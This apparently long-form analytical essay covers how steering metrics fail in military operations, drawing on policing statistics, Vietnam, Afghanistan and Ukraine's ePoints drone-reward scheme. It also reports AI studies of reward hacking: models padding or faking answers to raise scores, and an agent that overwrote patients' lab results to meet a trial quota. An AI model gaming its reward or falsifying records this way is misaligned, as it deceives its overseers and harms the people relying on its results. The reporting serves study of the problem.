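A program that ranks targets by a score is built to maximize that score, because the government's objective affects the ranking only through the score. Leaders therefore have no reason to trust the program's numbers without evidence.

Training can produce the same behaviour in a model that was capable of better. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model against a proxy score. On 84 test questions, the score ended up near 0.99 while almost all the answers were wrong. The model had learned to write until it ran out of space without giving an answer in the required format. Like metric 1, the score now barely changed whatever happened, but it did not produce the good behaviour that metric 1 does.

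AI agents are harder to classify. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 office-like tasks, each with rules to obey and a performance target that was hard to reach honestly. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model declared the lab results of 25 ineligible patients to be data-entry errors and overwrote them. Across all tasks, the share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20. Between older and newer models, the rate fell in five of nine model families and rose in four.

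An agent's type can also change with its surroundings. Two of the tasks required nearly the same statistical check on experimental data, but agents committed violations in 66.7 percent of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5 percent when preparing a grant renewal. Blanken and Lepore treat each agent as one of two fixed types, with leaders unsure which. A defence ministry, however, might test an agent in one role, find it honest and then deploy it in a role where it isn't. None of the tasks was military, and other AI models scored the runs, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a war. Still, they make it unwise to assume that an agent is aligned, the assumption that makes leaders too optimistic.

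### How to hold an indicator out

In the invented operation against the rocket militia, the force steers by the number of launchers destroyed. The obvious held-out indicator is the number of displaced residents living at home. The force knows that this number matters, because the cabinet wrote it into the terminal objective. But the government withholds the readings, including which households answered, what they said and how the total moved each month. Police in England and Wales likewise know that a national crime survey exists, but they can't change its results by leaving a burglary out of their own records.

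A body other than the force has to collect the figure, as Stumborg and colleagues recommend. The British crime survey belongs to the national statistics office, and Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* notes that changes in how police record crime don't affect it. In the invented operation, the statistics office could telephone a fresh random sample of displaced households every month. (Who should staff such a body is a question for the section on assessment cells.)

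The readings then have to stay off the commanders' dashboards and out of promotions. A score can do a lot of damage when promotions depend on it. In 2014, the US Air Force announced a cheating incident involving 92 nuclear missile crew members at Malmstrom Air Force Base (Lyle, *Air Force leaders announce accountability actions, way forward for ICBM force*). The pass mark on their tests was 90 percent, but officers seeking promotion had pressed subordinates for perfect scores, according to Exchange Monitor's *ICBM Force Leaders Removed From Command in Cheating Scandal*. Most crews probably didn't need to cheat to pass. When the Air Force retested them, 97 of the first 100 passed, which Air Force Global Strike Command said matched the historical average.

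The Air Force responded by recording only a pass or a fail. This took away the reward for a perfect score, but it also keeps anyone reading the records from seeing average scores slip from 99 to 91. A held-out design would have sent the exact scores to an office with no say in promotions.

Keeping readings away from software is harder, because they can influence a system that was never trained on them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes several ways protected data can leak. Developers may train on the data or use it to choose between versions of a model. Expected answers can also end up almost word for word in a system's written instructions. Even a summary figure leaks information if people repeatedly use it to decide what to keep and when to stop. A contractor in the invented operation might try three versions of the ranking program and keep the one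 that ran while the most families returned. The survey would then be steering the software, even though no survey answers were in the training data.

To catch leaks, the statistics office can log everyone who opens the file and plant a canary, an item that should never affect anything outside the file. Wahi describes a test question with a deliberately wrong answer in the key, so a system that gives that answer has probably seen the key. The statistics office could add an invented village to its file, leave it out of the totals, and watch for the name in a unit's briefing or a program's output. Wahi treats a tripped canary as a warning, not proof of cheating, since coincidence or a bug can also trip it. A leak may also bypass the canary, so an untripped one is only weak evidence that the file is secure.

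Wahi also suggests keeping a final set of data untouched, in case the regular held-out set gradually becomes part of development. For the invented operation, this final set could be data on electricity use in the abandoned houses, which the cabinet would look at only when it votes on renewal after 180 days.

### Reading a widening gap

If a steering indicator keeps improving while a held-out one does not, the steering indicator may have stopped tracking the objective. The best-documented case comes from policing. Police Foundation's *Crime is up* (2018) compares police records in England and Wales with survey estimates of how many crimes victims had reported to the police. After a new recording standard in 2002, police recorded about nine crimes for every ten reported, but by 2012/13 they were recording about seven. For household burglary, the ratio fell from 0.88 to 0.6. The usual explanation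 is that the standard had lost emphasis while pressure to show falling crime gave forces a reason not to record it.

Inspectors and a parliamentary committee then exposed the problem, and the ratio rose again. It passed twelve recorded crimes for every ten that the survey estimated had been reported, and for violence it reached two to one. The excess came from differences between the two series rather than from police inventing assaults on that scale. The survey's headline figures leave out children, businesses and people in care homes, and a change to the counting rules had made police record more reports from third parties. The survey also asks about the previous twelve months, so it lags behind police figures. Two honestly compiled series can therefore diverge, and a change in the gap between them is more informative than its size.

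The 2025 American air campaign against the Houthis in Yemen showed an obvious gap between military metrics and the political objective. The defence secretary's stated goal was to reopen commercial shipping in the Red Sea. Six weeks in, CENTCOM, the US command in the region, reported over 800 targets struck, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Has Struck Over 1,000 Houthi Targets in Renewed Campaign* soon reported more than 1,000. Houthi ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 69 percent and drone attacks by 55 percent, according to Military Times' *US says it's hit more than 800 targets in Houthi bombing campaign* (2025). Yet shipping companies still stayed away. Suez Canal traffic had fallen by more than 60 percent since the Houthi attacks began, according to gCaptain's *Operation Rough Rider*.

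The campaign ended after 52 days with an agreement that, according to CTC Sentinel (2025), protected only US military vessels and US-flagged ships. Canal traffic would make a good held-out indicator for such a campaign, because the force doesn't produce the figure and ship owners risk their own money when they choose a route. Ship owners may have needed more than a few weeks of fewer attacks before they trusted the route, so the gap between the target count and canal traffic isn't evidence that anyone padded the count.

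Launchers destroyed and residents returning are measured in different units, so planners cannot subtract one from the other. Wahi recommends declaring a common scale and comparing any gap with its starting value. In the invented operation, planners could predict before the first strike that 100 residents will return for each launcher destroyed. The gap is then the predicted returns minus the returns counted in the survey.

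| Month | Launchers destroyed so far | Residents home, predicted | Residents home, by survey | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5,000 | 4,600 | 400 |
| 2 | 110 | 11,000 | 10,200 | 800 |
| 3 | 180 | 18,000 | 10,400 | 7,600 |
| 4 | 260 | 26,000 | 10,100 | 15,900 |

If the survey's margin of error is 1,000 people, the first two gaps fall within it. The third exceeds it and should prompt questions. It appears two months before the launcher count could meet the cabinet's written test for failure. The militia may have started building decoys, the strikes themselves may be frightening families, or parents may be waiting for the school year to end. The statistics office can't tell which from the gap alone, so it has to ask the families who stayed away.

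The good agreement in the first two months should have given little reassurance, because an indicator that tracks well at first can still fail at extreme values. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in AI training. A gap that suddenly closes is also suspicious, because the list of households to be surveyed may have leaked, allowing units to visit those households first.

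### What commanders need to know

Commanders will object that the government is withholding the information they most need. An officer who doesn't know that his strikes are keeping families away will keep ordering them, and people may die as a result.

The objection is right about causes and warnings. If interviewers hear that strikes are landing near a school, the statistics office should tell the commander that day. It can also pass on families' reasons for staying away, as long as it removes names and places that would identify the sample. Commanders would still have their own intelligence and the daily count of rockets landing. They would lose only the running total and the breakdown by unit area, which a superior could use to rank units.

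The missile crews' pass mark suggests how to give commanders a little more information. A pass or fail is enough to tell a commander whether a crew can do its job. The cabinet could similarly tell the commander once a quarter whether returns are on course. Each message reveals something about the held-out figure, and if the cabinet dismisses a commander after two bad quarters, his successor will learn which figure to chase. Leaders can't avoid this entirely, because a figure that never affects a decision is useless. They can limit it by using the held-out figure only to decide whether to continue or change the strategy, and never to compare units. They can also vary which held-out figures they consult, which is a form of the random selection of indicators covered in a later section.

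Blanken and Lepore advise leaders to focus instead on finding a metric whose response to the force's choices is as close as possible to that of the political goal, so that pursuing the metric also advances the goal. A government should do this too, because a better steering indicator leaves fewer problems for the held-out one to detect. But in their model no available metric matches the goal perfectly, so leaders still need a way to find out how far off theirs is.

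Political leaders may themselves undermine this separation. In *Substitute for Victory*, a thesis on performance measurement in war, Larsen argues that politicians have used such numbers to show the media and the public that a war is succeeding, and that military commands have used them partly to evade political interference. A minister who sees that 10,200 residents are home in the second month will be tempted to announce it, and everyone in the chain of command will then know which number the minister wants to see rise.

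## Choosing indicators that fail in different ways

A held-out survey gives leaders one figure that units have no reason to chase, but it can still be wrong. For example, families may tell a government interviewer what they think the government wants to hear. The usual remedy is to consult several indicators, as Stumborg and colleagues recommend. This helps more when the indicators don't all go wrong at the same time, which matters more than how many there are.

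Suppose that k indicators all estimate the same thing, such as the militia's remaining ability to fire rockets. Each has an error with variance s², a measure of how large its errors usually are. The errors of any two have a correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The sum of the k errors then has a variance of ks² + k(k − 1)rs², where the first term comes from the individual indicators and the second from the pairs. Dividing by k² gives the error variance of their average:

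s²(r + (1 − r)/k)

Adding indicators shrinks only the second term. However many a staff collects, the error variance never falls below rs².

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of ten averaged, relative to one | Independent indicators that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28% | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 82% | 1.2 |

In the invented operation, a staff might track launchers destroyed, storage sites destroyed and an AI estimate of the militia's strength. If all three come from drone video, good decoys will distort all three. School enrolment, shop openings and radar counts of rocket landings in the district can be wrong for other reasons, since a head teacher may pad the roll, shopkeepers may open for a holiday, and a radar can break down. Analysts choosing indicators can ask what single event would make two of them wrong at once. The militia could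 cause such an event by holding its fire for two months while it rearms. Rocket counts, shop openings and school enrolment would all improve together, so a correlation measured in the past may not last.

Agreement among indicators is weak evidence that they are right. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone can't reveal an error that all the scorers share, because a shared error leaves their disagreement unchanged. Detecting such an error requires evidence from outside the group, which is one more reason to have a held-out survey.

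They also derive an upper limit on how much the winning option's average score overstates its merit, assuming that very large errors are rare. The limit grows with the standard deviation of the error and with the square root of the logarithm of the number of options. Averaging ten indicators instead of using one lowers the limit by only 9 percent if their correlation is 0.8, but by 47 percent if it is 0.2. Searching a thousand options instead of three multiplies the limit by 2.5, which more than cancels even the larger reduction.

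### Panels of AI judges

AI developers have tested these ideas more thoroughly than armies have, because they often use one model to score another's work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 91 percent of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have produced fewer than one such case.

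Buying models from different companies makes their errors somewhat less correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Even so, its 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. A defence ministry that hires three contractors to count launchers from the same drone video should expect much less information than three independent counts would provide.

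Another set of experiments tested what happens to such scores when a system is optimized to raise them. A reward model is an AI model that predicts how much people would like an answer, and developers use its score to train or steer a language model. Over-optimization occurs when the score keeps rising after the answers have begun to get worse. An ensemble combines several reward models in the hope that no single model's mistakes will dominate.

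Early results were encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data from different random starting points, and treated a larger model's scores as the truth. In some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the data to imitate disagreement among people. They then generated up to 12,500 answers to each question and kept the one with the best combined score. With the mislabelled data, averaging the five scores still led to over-optimization, but taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed, prevented it. When they trained the language model on the scores, these two rules also needed a small penalty for drifting from the original model, a limit covered in a later section.

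In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) worked with human preferences and reached less optimistic conclusions. They compared ensembles of five reward models that differed from the start of training with ensembles that differed only in the last stage. In one summarisation test, answers chosen by the more varied ensemble beat the original model's answers 90 percent of the time, against 87.3 percent for the less varied ensemble and 85.3 percent for a single reward model. Yet the reward models also shared some biases. Lists appeared in about 8 percent of the answers that people had rated, but in about half of a chatbot's answers after training against the varied ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, but in a test that rewarded factual accuracy they became shorter and dropped numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushed the answers far from the reward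 models' own training data, where all five made the same errors.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) bears out this warning. It describes a small language model trained on school mathematics, with rewards for answers that an AI evaluator judged correct. Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, as the model learned to pad wrong answers with empty assurances that they were right. Averaging the verdicts of four different evaluators made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Showing the evaluator the true answer for 1 percent of the questions largely prevented it.

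In a military setting, this suggests spending less on extra classifiers and more on checking. Inspectors or agents on the ground could examine a random sample of the launchers the software reports as destroyed. The comparison with school mathematics is limited, because there the correct answer is the objective itself, whereas the confirmed destruction of a launcher is still only a proxy for the political objective.

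Afrin and Shihab also compared six ways of using five AI judges, including the plain average, the lowest score and the best single judge. None was clearly better than the plain average at picking good answers. Compared with single judges, the panel of five overstated the chosen answer's quality much less but was only slightly better at choosing answers. The test was weak because the model that supplied the answers solved only 3 percent of the problems. Still, Eisenstein and colleagues also found only small differences between rules for combining scores, which suggests that the rule matters less than the variety of the judges when they are all estimating the same thing.

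### Combining indicators of different things

The rule matters much more when indicators measure different things, because it then determines how much of one a system may give up for another. Suppose the ranking program in the invented operation compares three plans for the coming month. The program does not use the residents' survey, so a separate model forecasts how many people each plan would bring home or drive away, based on how close the strikes would be to houses and roads.

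| Plan | Launchers destroyed | Forecast change in residents at home | Weighted sum | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | −1,500 | 5,500 | −1.5 |
| B | 45 | +600 | 5,100 | 0.6 |
| C | 35 | +900 | 4,400 | 0.7 |

The weighted sum gives 100 points for each launcher destroyed and one for each resident who returns, because planners originally expected 100 residents to return for every launcher destroyed. It ranks plan A first, even though plan A drives 1,500 people from their homes. As with the penalty for civilian deaths, a larger weight on residents would only raise the number of launchers needed to outweigh them.

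A worst-score rule first puts the indicators on a common scale, here as a share of monthly goals of 50 launchers and 1,000 residents. It then judges each plan by its lower share, so it picks plan C. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this type of rule as a game in which an opponent chooses the weights that make an option look worst. The rule prevents a very high launcher count from hiding a disastrous result on the other indicator. However, one noisy or badly scaled indicator can determine which plan is chosen, and the goals that set the scale are as much a political choice as the weights.

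If each indicator has a pass mark, the program discards any plan that fails to meet one of them. If plans must destroy at least 30 launchers and bring home at least 500 residents, the program discards plan A, just as it would discard a plan that exceeded the ceiling on civilian deaths. It can then rank the remaining plans by launchers destroyed, which favours plan B, or leave the choice to the commander. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a formal version for language models, in which training maximises some objectives subject to minimum thresholds on the others.

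Keeping the indicators separate leaves the trade-off to the commander, who sees both columns and has to decide. A commander can do this for three plans, but with three thousand, some rule has to produce the shortlist. Removing only the plans that do worse than another on both indicators would eliminate none of the three plans here.

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained language models to translate English into easy Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score. The readability score varied more from one answer to the next, so it dominated the sum. One model avoided difficult Japanese words until it stopped using Japanese characters at all. In one example it wrote English, which earned 0.99 for readability. A launcher count could dominate in the same way if it differed widely between plans while forecasts of returns hardly changed. Ichihara and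 colleagues fixed the problem in their tests by rescaling each score by its own spread.

Rescaling is not enough when one reward is much easier to earn than the other. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) gave models one reward for correct answers to mathematics problems and another for short answers. One model trained on the sum of the two learned to give a bare guess, which was short but usually wrong. They prove that, in a simplified setting, any rule that treats the two rewards alike pushes training towards the easier one, even if the model initially favours the harder one. In their experiments, lowering the weight on brevity only delayed the collapse.

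Li and colleagues responded by giving credit for brevity only when the answer was correct. One model then solved 58 percent of problems within four tries, compared with 22 percent when the rewards were added together, and its answers were still 44 percent shorter than those of a model trained for correctness alone. The rule sets a pass mark on the most important indicator. Li and colleagues had to train on each reward separately to find out which one to protect, but a cabinet with a terminal objective has already made that choice. In the invented operation, a plan would earn nothing for launchers until it met the mark for returning residents.

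A pass mark also has weaknesses. Methods that trained models under constraints also lost accuracy in these experiments, so a threshold enforced only by a training penalty may not hold. Removing plans that miss the mark before ranking the rest is stricter, but among thousands of plans, some will pass only because their forecasts happen to be too high. Planners should therefore set the mark above the true minimum by at least the usual forecast error. They should also expect little effort beyond the mark, since a plan gains nothing by exceeding it.

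### How a reward for one task empties another

Some parts of an objective have no good indicator. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that when an employer rewards the parts that do, workers can neglect the rest. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, so time spent on one is unavailable for the others. For example, if a school ties pay to test scores, teachers may neglect encouraging curiosity and teaching clear writing, which the tests don't capture.

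Suppose an army unit has 100 patrol hours a week and can use them to hunt launchers or to guard the road that families take home. An hour of hunting earns two points towards its commander's evaluation. An hour on the road earns one, because the only indicator of road safety is poor and his superiors give it little weight. A unit that cares only about points will spend all 100 hours hunting rather than divide them two to one, because each hour it moves from the road to hunting gains a point. The second indicator therefore has no effect on how the unit spends its time. To get both jobs done, the last hour spent on each would have to earn the same reward, and an hour spent on a task that nobody can measure earns nothing.

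Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an essential task can't be measured, the best contract may be a flat wage with no reward for performance. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for any other task that competes with it for time. This supports keeping launcher counts out of promotion decisions even if the counts are accurate. They also suggest splitting the work. One unit could hunt launchers while another guards the road under an officer whose superiors judge him by observation.

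The flat wage works because people will do some of their job without a reward for each part of it, which a ranking program won't do. Splitting the work applies better to a program, although this extrapolates from a theory about employees. The commander could decide how many aircraft and patrols go to the road, and let the program choose only among launcher strikes with the remaining forces.

### Hamlet scores and district colours

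From 1967, American district advisers in Vietnam graded hamlets from A to E on the six factors of the Hamlet Evaluation System, which covered enemy military and political activity, local defences, administration, welfare and the economy. One adviser usually supplied all six grades for dozens of hamlets, so if he couldn't visit a hamlet after dark, or trusted a district chief who lied to him, the error could affect every grade. Mushen and Schroden add that combining the grades into one national figure lost the local detail that explained them. At the end of 1967, a month before the Tet Offensive, the system put about two-thirds of the population in relatively secure places.

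A revised version, introduced around 1970, relied more on factual questions. A computer now combined the answers to 169 questions into a security score between 1 and 5, then rounded it to a whole number, which helped determine where American aircraft bombed. Hamlets just above and just below a rounding threshold were nearly alike, but those that rounded down received more bombs. The economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubín compared these hamlets in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018) and found that bombing increased communist military and political activity and weakened local government.

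This is the closest historical parallel to a modern targeting program. A poor score led to a hamlet being bombed, which could worsen its next score and lead to more bombing. Asking 169 questions did not prevent this, because the military acted on a single score that combined the answers. Dell and Querubín used some of the separate answers to detect the harm, so part of the evidence that bombing was backfiring was already in the system.

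NATO's later mission in Afghanistan rated each of the country's 407 districts on a five-point scale from insurgent control to government control. According to the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, each rating drew on governance, security, infrastructure, the economy and communications. The military acknowledged that the ratings were partly subjective. The five factors were also not independent. For example, insurgents who held the only road into a district could lower its security and also keep assessors from seeing whether its clinic was open.

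Combining ratings from different places can mislead even if every rating is correct. *Embracing the Fog of War*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of a RAND book on assessment by Ben Connable, describes two hypothetical hamlets where roadside bombs are increasing. In one, a retreating enemy is making a last effort, while in the other, more insurgents are moving in. Adding the two counts hides this difference. Connable wanted assessments to keep local context, which written accounts can do better than averages.

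Still, the Afghan ratings did show a decline. The share of districts under government control or influence fell from 72 percent in late 2015 to 54 percent in October 2018. In 2019 the command stopped producing the ratings, saying they were of limited value for its decisions. That may have been true, but the move ended a worsening public series two years before the Afghan government fell.

### Too many numbers

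Critics' best argument against using many indicators also comes from the Afghan war. In *Are We Winning Yet?*, War on the Rocks editor Mark Stout recounts that in 2009 the military offered a colleague a drive holding 47 terabytes of metrics on the war. With that much data, he argues, anyone can make "a convincing case for pretty much anything". He would rather ask a few outside experts with good judgement and leave them free to ignore the data. Mushen and Schroden likewise report that some recent commanders chose metrics to suit the message they wanted to send to political leaders and the public.

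Indicators that fail in different ways make this temptation worse. Suppose each of ten independent indicators has a one-in-five chance of improving in a given quarter by luck. The chance that at least one improves is 89 percent, so a minister who wants good news will usually find some. If the ten moved together, the minister would less often have a lone flattering figure to pick out.

Part of the answer comes from the formula for averages, which shows that the first few indicators provide most of the benefit. At a correlation of 0.2, averaging five indicators cuts the error variance to 36 percent of a single indicator's, and averaging ten cuts it only to 28 percent. Kohli's first five judges similarly supplied 90 percent of the independence that all nine did. A staff that tracks five well-chosen indicators therefore loses little compared with one that tracks fifty, and its analysts have time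 to find out why a figure moved. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* also predicts that combining proxies will help, but leaves the design of the rules to future work.

To keep leaders from picking the indicators they prefer, the cabinet can fix the list before the operation, along with the direction each indicator should move and any pass mark. Every report would then show all five indicators in the same order, including the ones that got worse. Anyone who wanted to drop an indicator would have to give written reasons and publish its last reading. Under such a rule, NATO's command could still have ended its district ratings, but it would have had to say which other indicator would show that the government was losing ground.

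## Changing the indicators and their weights

Fixing indicators in advance stops leaders from choosing flattering ones, but it also gives their subordinates time to learn how to raise each number. The war may change too, so that a target worth pursuing in March matters little by September. A government can respond by reweighting its indicators, rotating them on a schedule or drawing them at random.

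Reweighting keeps the same indicators and changes how much each one counts. If the militia in the invented operation switched from truck-mounted launchers to tubes that two men can carry, the defence ministry could lower the points for a truck and raise them for a crew. This keeps rewards in line with current priorities. It doesn't protect against gaming, because units know the new weights and can exploit them as they did the old ones.

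Scheduled rotation replaces indicators on dates the ministry sets in advance, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. This limits how long a trick keeps working, since a unit that has learned to pass off decoys as launchers must start again once the ministry stops counting launchers. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, recommends setting a review date for every metric and triggers for an earlier review, because metrics tend to go wrong as people's behaviour changes.

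The ministry announces a pool of indicators and, after the month is over, randomly draws the ones it will score. Units then can't tell which number is worth faking. Stumborg and colleagues had this practice in mind when they advised analysts to randomize their measures over time.

### How Ukraine's ePoints scheme works

The best-documented wartime example of reweighting is Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus, usually called ePoints. The Ministry of Digital Transformation, then under Mykhailo Fedorov, started it as a pilot in August 2024 (Shevko 2025, *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*). Units earn points for the targets they hit and exchange them for equipment, which makes the points a steering indicator.

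To claim a hit, a unit generally needs two videos, one from the attacking drone as it closes in and one from a second drone that shows the result. The unit uploads them to Delta, the military's system for sharing battlefield information. Analysts in an unmarked Kyiv office check each video, decide which unit deserves the credit and label the target "hit" or "destroyed", according to BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. They review thousands of claims a day and find dug-in artillery the hardest to judge.

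Units spend their points on Brave1 Market, a government website where they order directly from manufacturers and the defence ministry pays. *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) reports that in the market's first year, units ordered equipment worth $1 billion, and more than 400 of them received about 500,000 drones, ground robots and electronic systems. These deliveries supplement central supply, and Shevko reports that in many units the scheme provides only about a fifth of the drones. The ministry also publishes a ranking of units by points.

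Accounts differ on who sets the values. A Telegraph report reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2026) says the military leadership decides, while Time's *War Games* describes Fedorov adjusting an algorithm that he controls. Shevko's account partly reconciles the two. Top drone commanders argued about the values at monthly briefings led by Oleksandr Syrskyi, then the commander-in-chief, and one briefing led to a higher value for infantry. Fedorov told the BBC that his team could propose changes based on the data, but that "the foundation is always military strategy".

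According to The Washington Post, the values are officially classified, although Fedorov posted one on social media. They would be hard to keep secret anyway, because a reward can influence units only if the units know what it is for.

### What a tank, a soldier and a drone pilot were worth

Sources disagree on how many points a destroyed tank earned. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Drone units competition awards e-points for the most kills* gave the value as eight in August 2025, but every other account gives 40. Kabachynskyi's *How Ukraine Turned a Point-Based Rewards System Into an Effective Model* includes an undated list, apparently from spring 2025, with the value of 40, and the BBC reported the same figure that July. LaPresse (2025) repeated it from The New York Times in October, and Brave1's director gave it again in mid-2026, according to Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints”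 systems for decentralised procurement*. A tank was therefore almost certainly worth 40 points throughout. The October value for wounding a soldier was eight, so the Inquirer may have confused the two entries.

| Date of report | Soldier | Tank | Drone pilot | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 6 | 40 destroyed, 20 damaged | not given | Kabachynskyi |
| July 2025 | 6 | 40 destroyed, 20 damaged | not given | BBC |
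| August 2025 | not given | 8 | 25 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| October 2025 | 12 killed, 8 wounded | 40 | 25 killed, 15 wounded | LaPresse |
| Mid-2026 | 12 | 40 destroyed, 20 immobilised | not given | Petrov |

The value of a soldier rose at least twice. It started at two points according to the BBC, three according to Shevko and four according to Time, and reached six by April 2025. Laichter says it doubled to 12 in September 2025, when Russia was relying more on small groups of infantry. But Shevko had reported a value of "up to 12 points" in June, and The Star's *Points for the kill* (2025) puts a July strike on two soldiers at up to 24. Some soldiers may have been worth 12 points before that became the general rate, or the July figure may apply later point values to an earlier strike.

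A tank's value stayed the same, but its value relative to a soldier's fell. At two points per soldier, a tank was worth as much as 20 soldiers. At six points it was worth fewer than seven, and at 12 a little over three. A ministry can therefore turn units away from one target just by raising the value of another.

The record of the reward for killing drone pilots is less clear. In June 2025 Oleksandr Karpiuk, an army officer and drone pilot, complained to Shevko that killing a skilled operator earned only 3.2 points. By August the figure was 25. Yet Laichter reports that in April 2026 the defence ministry introduced a reward worth twice the infantry rate, though 25 points was already about twice that rate. The April announcement may have formalised an existing rate or restored one that had lapsed.

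In September 2025 the government also added supply runs by ground robots to the scheme, according to dev.ua's *The government has expanded the "Drone Army.Bonus" program*. *Updated e-Points system*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes the addition of snipers, army helicopters and mobile air-defence groups in March 2026, when the ministry also introduced a bonus for new ways of using unmanned systems.

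Since the latest change, on 4 December 2026, short-range air-defence units have earned five times as many points for shooting down a jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 drone as for a slower Shahed-type drone with a piston engine. The reason is that a larger share of the jets was getting through. In the previous week, Ukraine shot down 77 percent of the jets and neutralised 91 percent of the other drones, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. About 255 jets got past the defences, compared with roughly 70 of the others.

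### What happened after each change

In April 2025, *Points for kills* quoted Fedorov as saying that raising the points for infantry from two to six had "doubled the number of destroyed enemies in one month". He told *Time* much the same.

The counts also rose after the September change, though less abruptly. In 2025, units recorded 819,737 hits on video, almost 240,000 of them on personnel, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Fedorov on results of Drone Army. Bonus* (2026). That averages about 20,000 soldiers a month. The December figure was 33,000, and the March 2026 figure was a record of more than 35,300 killed or seriously wounded, which the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment* (2026) links to the higher reward.

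None of this proves that the points caused the increase. The ministry raised the value of infantry because Russia was sending more small groups on foot and keeping its vehicles further back. That shift would have exposed more soldiers to Ukrainian drones even if the values had stayed the same. The Washington Post adds that Russian losses tend to rise in autumn and winter, when there is less foliage to hide in. Ukraine was also flying more drones, and more units were joining the scheme.

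The reward may also have changed what units film. A unit might not think it worthwhile to keep a second drone overhead to record a body for two points, but might for six or 12. Verified kills would then rise even if the true number of kills did not.

The mix of targets gives the ministry's explanation little support. If higher points had drawn units towards infantry, soldiers' share of hits should have grown. Instead, it fell from about 29 percent in 2025 to about 23 percent in March 2026, if the published totals count soldiers in the same way. The ministry announced the scheme's expansion that same month, so new kinds of target may have lowered the share.

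Two days after the December change, Ukraine's new commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that his forces were shooting down 80 percent of the jets (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). The fivefold reward may not explain the rise of three percentage points from the earlier week. Vivdych's figures imply that Russia launched about 1,100 jets that week. With that many launches, two weeks with the same underlying success rate would differ by at least three percentage points about one time in ten by chance, and more often if success varies from raid to raid. Units also could not have received better interceptors bought with the new reward points by then, since Kabachynskyi reports delivery times of two weeks to a month.

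The ministry could have learned more by giving the new values to half the units, chosen by lottery, a month before the rest. Russian tactics and the weather would have affected both groups. Manheim recommends comparisons of this kind, which let an organisation test an incentive while using it. Commanders might object to a month's delay for half the force, but that is a small drawback when the benefits of the change are uncertain.

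### Chasing points

Shevko reports that early in the scheme, some drone teams went after armoured vehicles while Russian infantry came dangerously close. Ukraine raised the value of infantry partly to fix this. The change led Karpiuk to complain that Ukraine was now "rewarding the elimination of cannon fodder" and that nobody had a reason to hunt the air-defence systems that shot down its most expensive aircraft. Each correction of the weights had led teams to neglect a different target, as Holmström and Milgrom's theory of competing tasks would predict.

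Some units also kept intelligence from their neighbours, and some moved drones from quiet sectors to busy ones, where there were more targets. A soldier named Dymytro told the BBC that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits and attacked vehicles that were already disabled. Al-Majdalani (2026), in *Gamified War in Ukraine*, also warns that units may waste scarce munitions on duplicate kills.

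The demand for proof causes another distortion. A pilot whose regiment flies 10 to 15 kilometres behind Russian lines told Shevko that those missions don't count because nobody can film the result. Units also use points to buy drones that earn them more points, so well-equipped units pull ahead of new ones and the ranking partly measures what each unit owned at the start.

Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the 429th Achilles drone regiment, responded by blaming a minority of selfish commanders, not the programme. He described an operation with a National Guard brigade in which each commander insisted that the other take credit for a contested vehicle. On this view, a good commander protects the sector before counting points.

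The scheme puts pressure on even unselfish commanders, who know that points bring drones and that drones keep their soldiers alive. Fedorenko is right that officers can set the points aside, and many surely do. But a ranking program would put attacking a tank ahead of protecting a threatened trench unless its designers had written in a rule against it.

### Footage and the law of armed conflict

*Ready Soldier One* (Lieber Institute, 2025), by two US Army lawyers, argues that the video requirement could help Ukraine obey the law of armed conflict, which protects civilians and soldiers who are out of the fight. A recording shows what the pilot could see at the moment of the strike, and investigators can examine it later. The lawyers also warn that units might withhold footage of questionable attacks, or strike on incomplete intelligence in the hope of getting new equipment.

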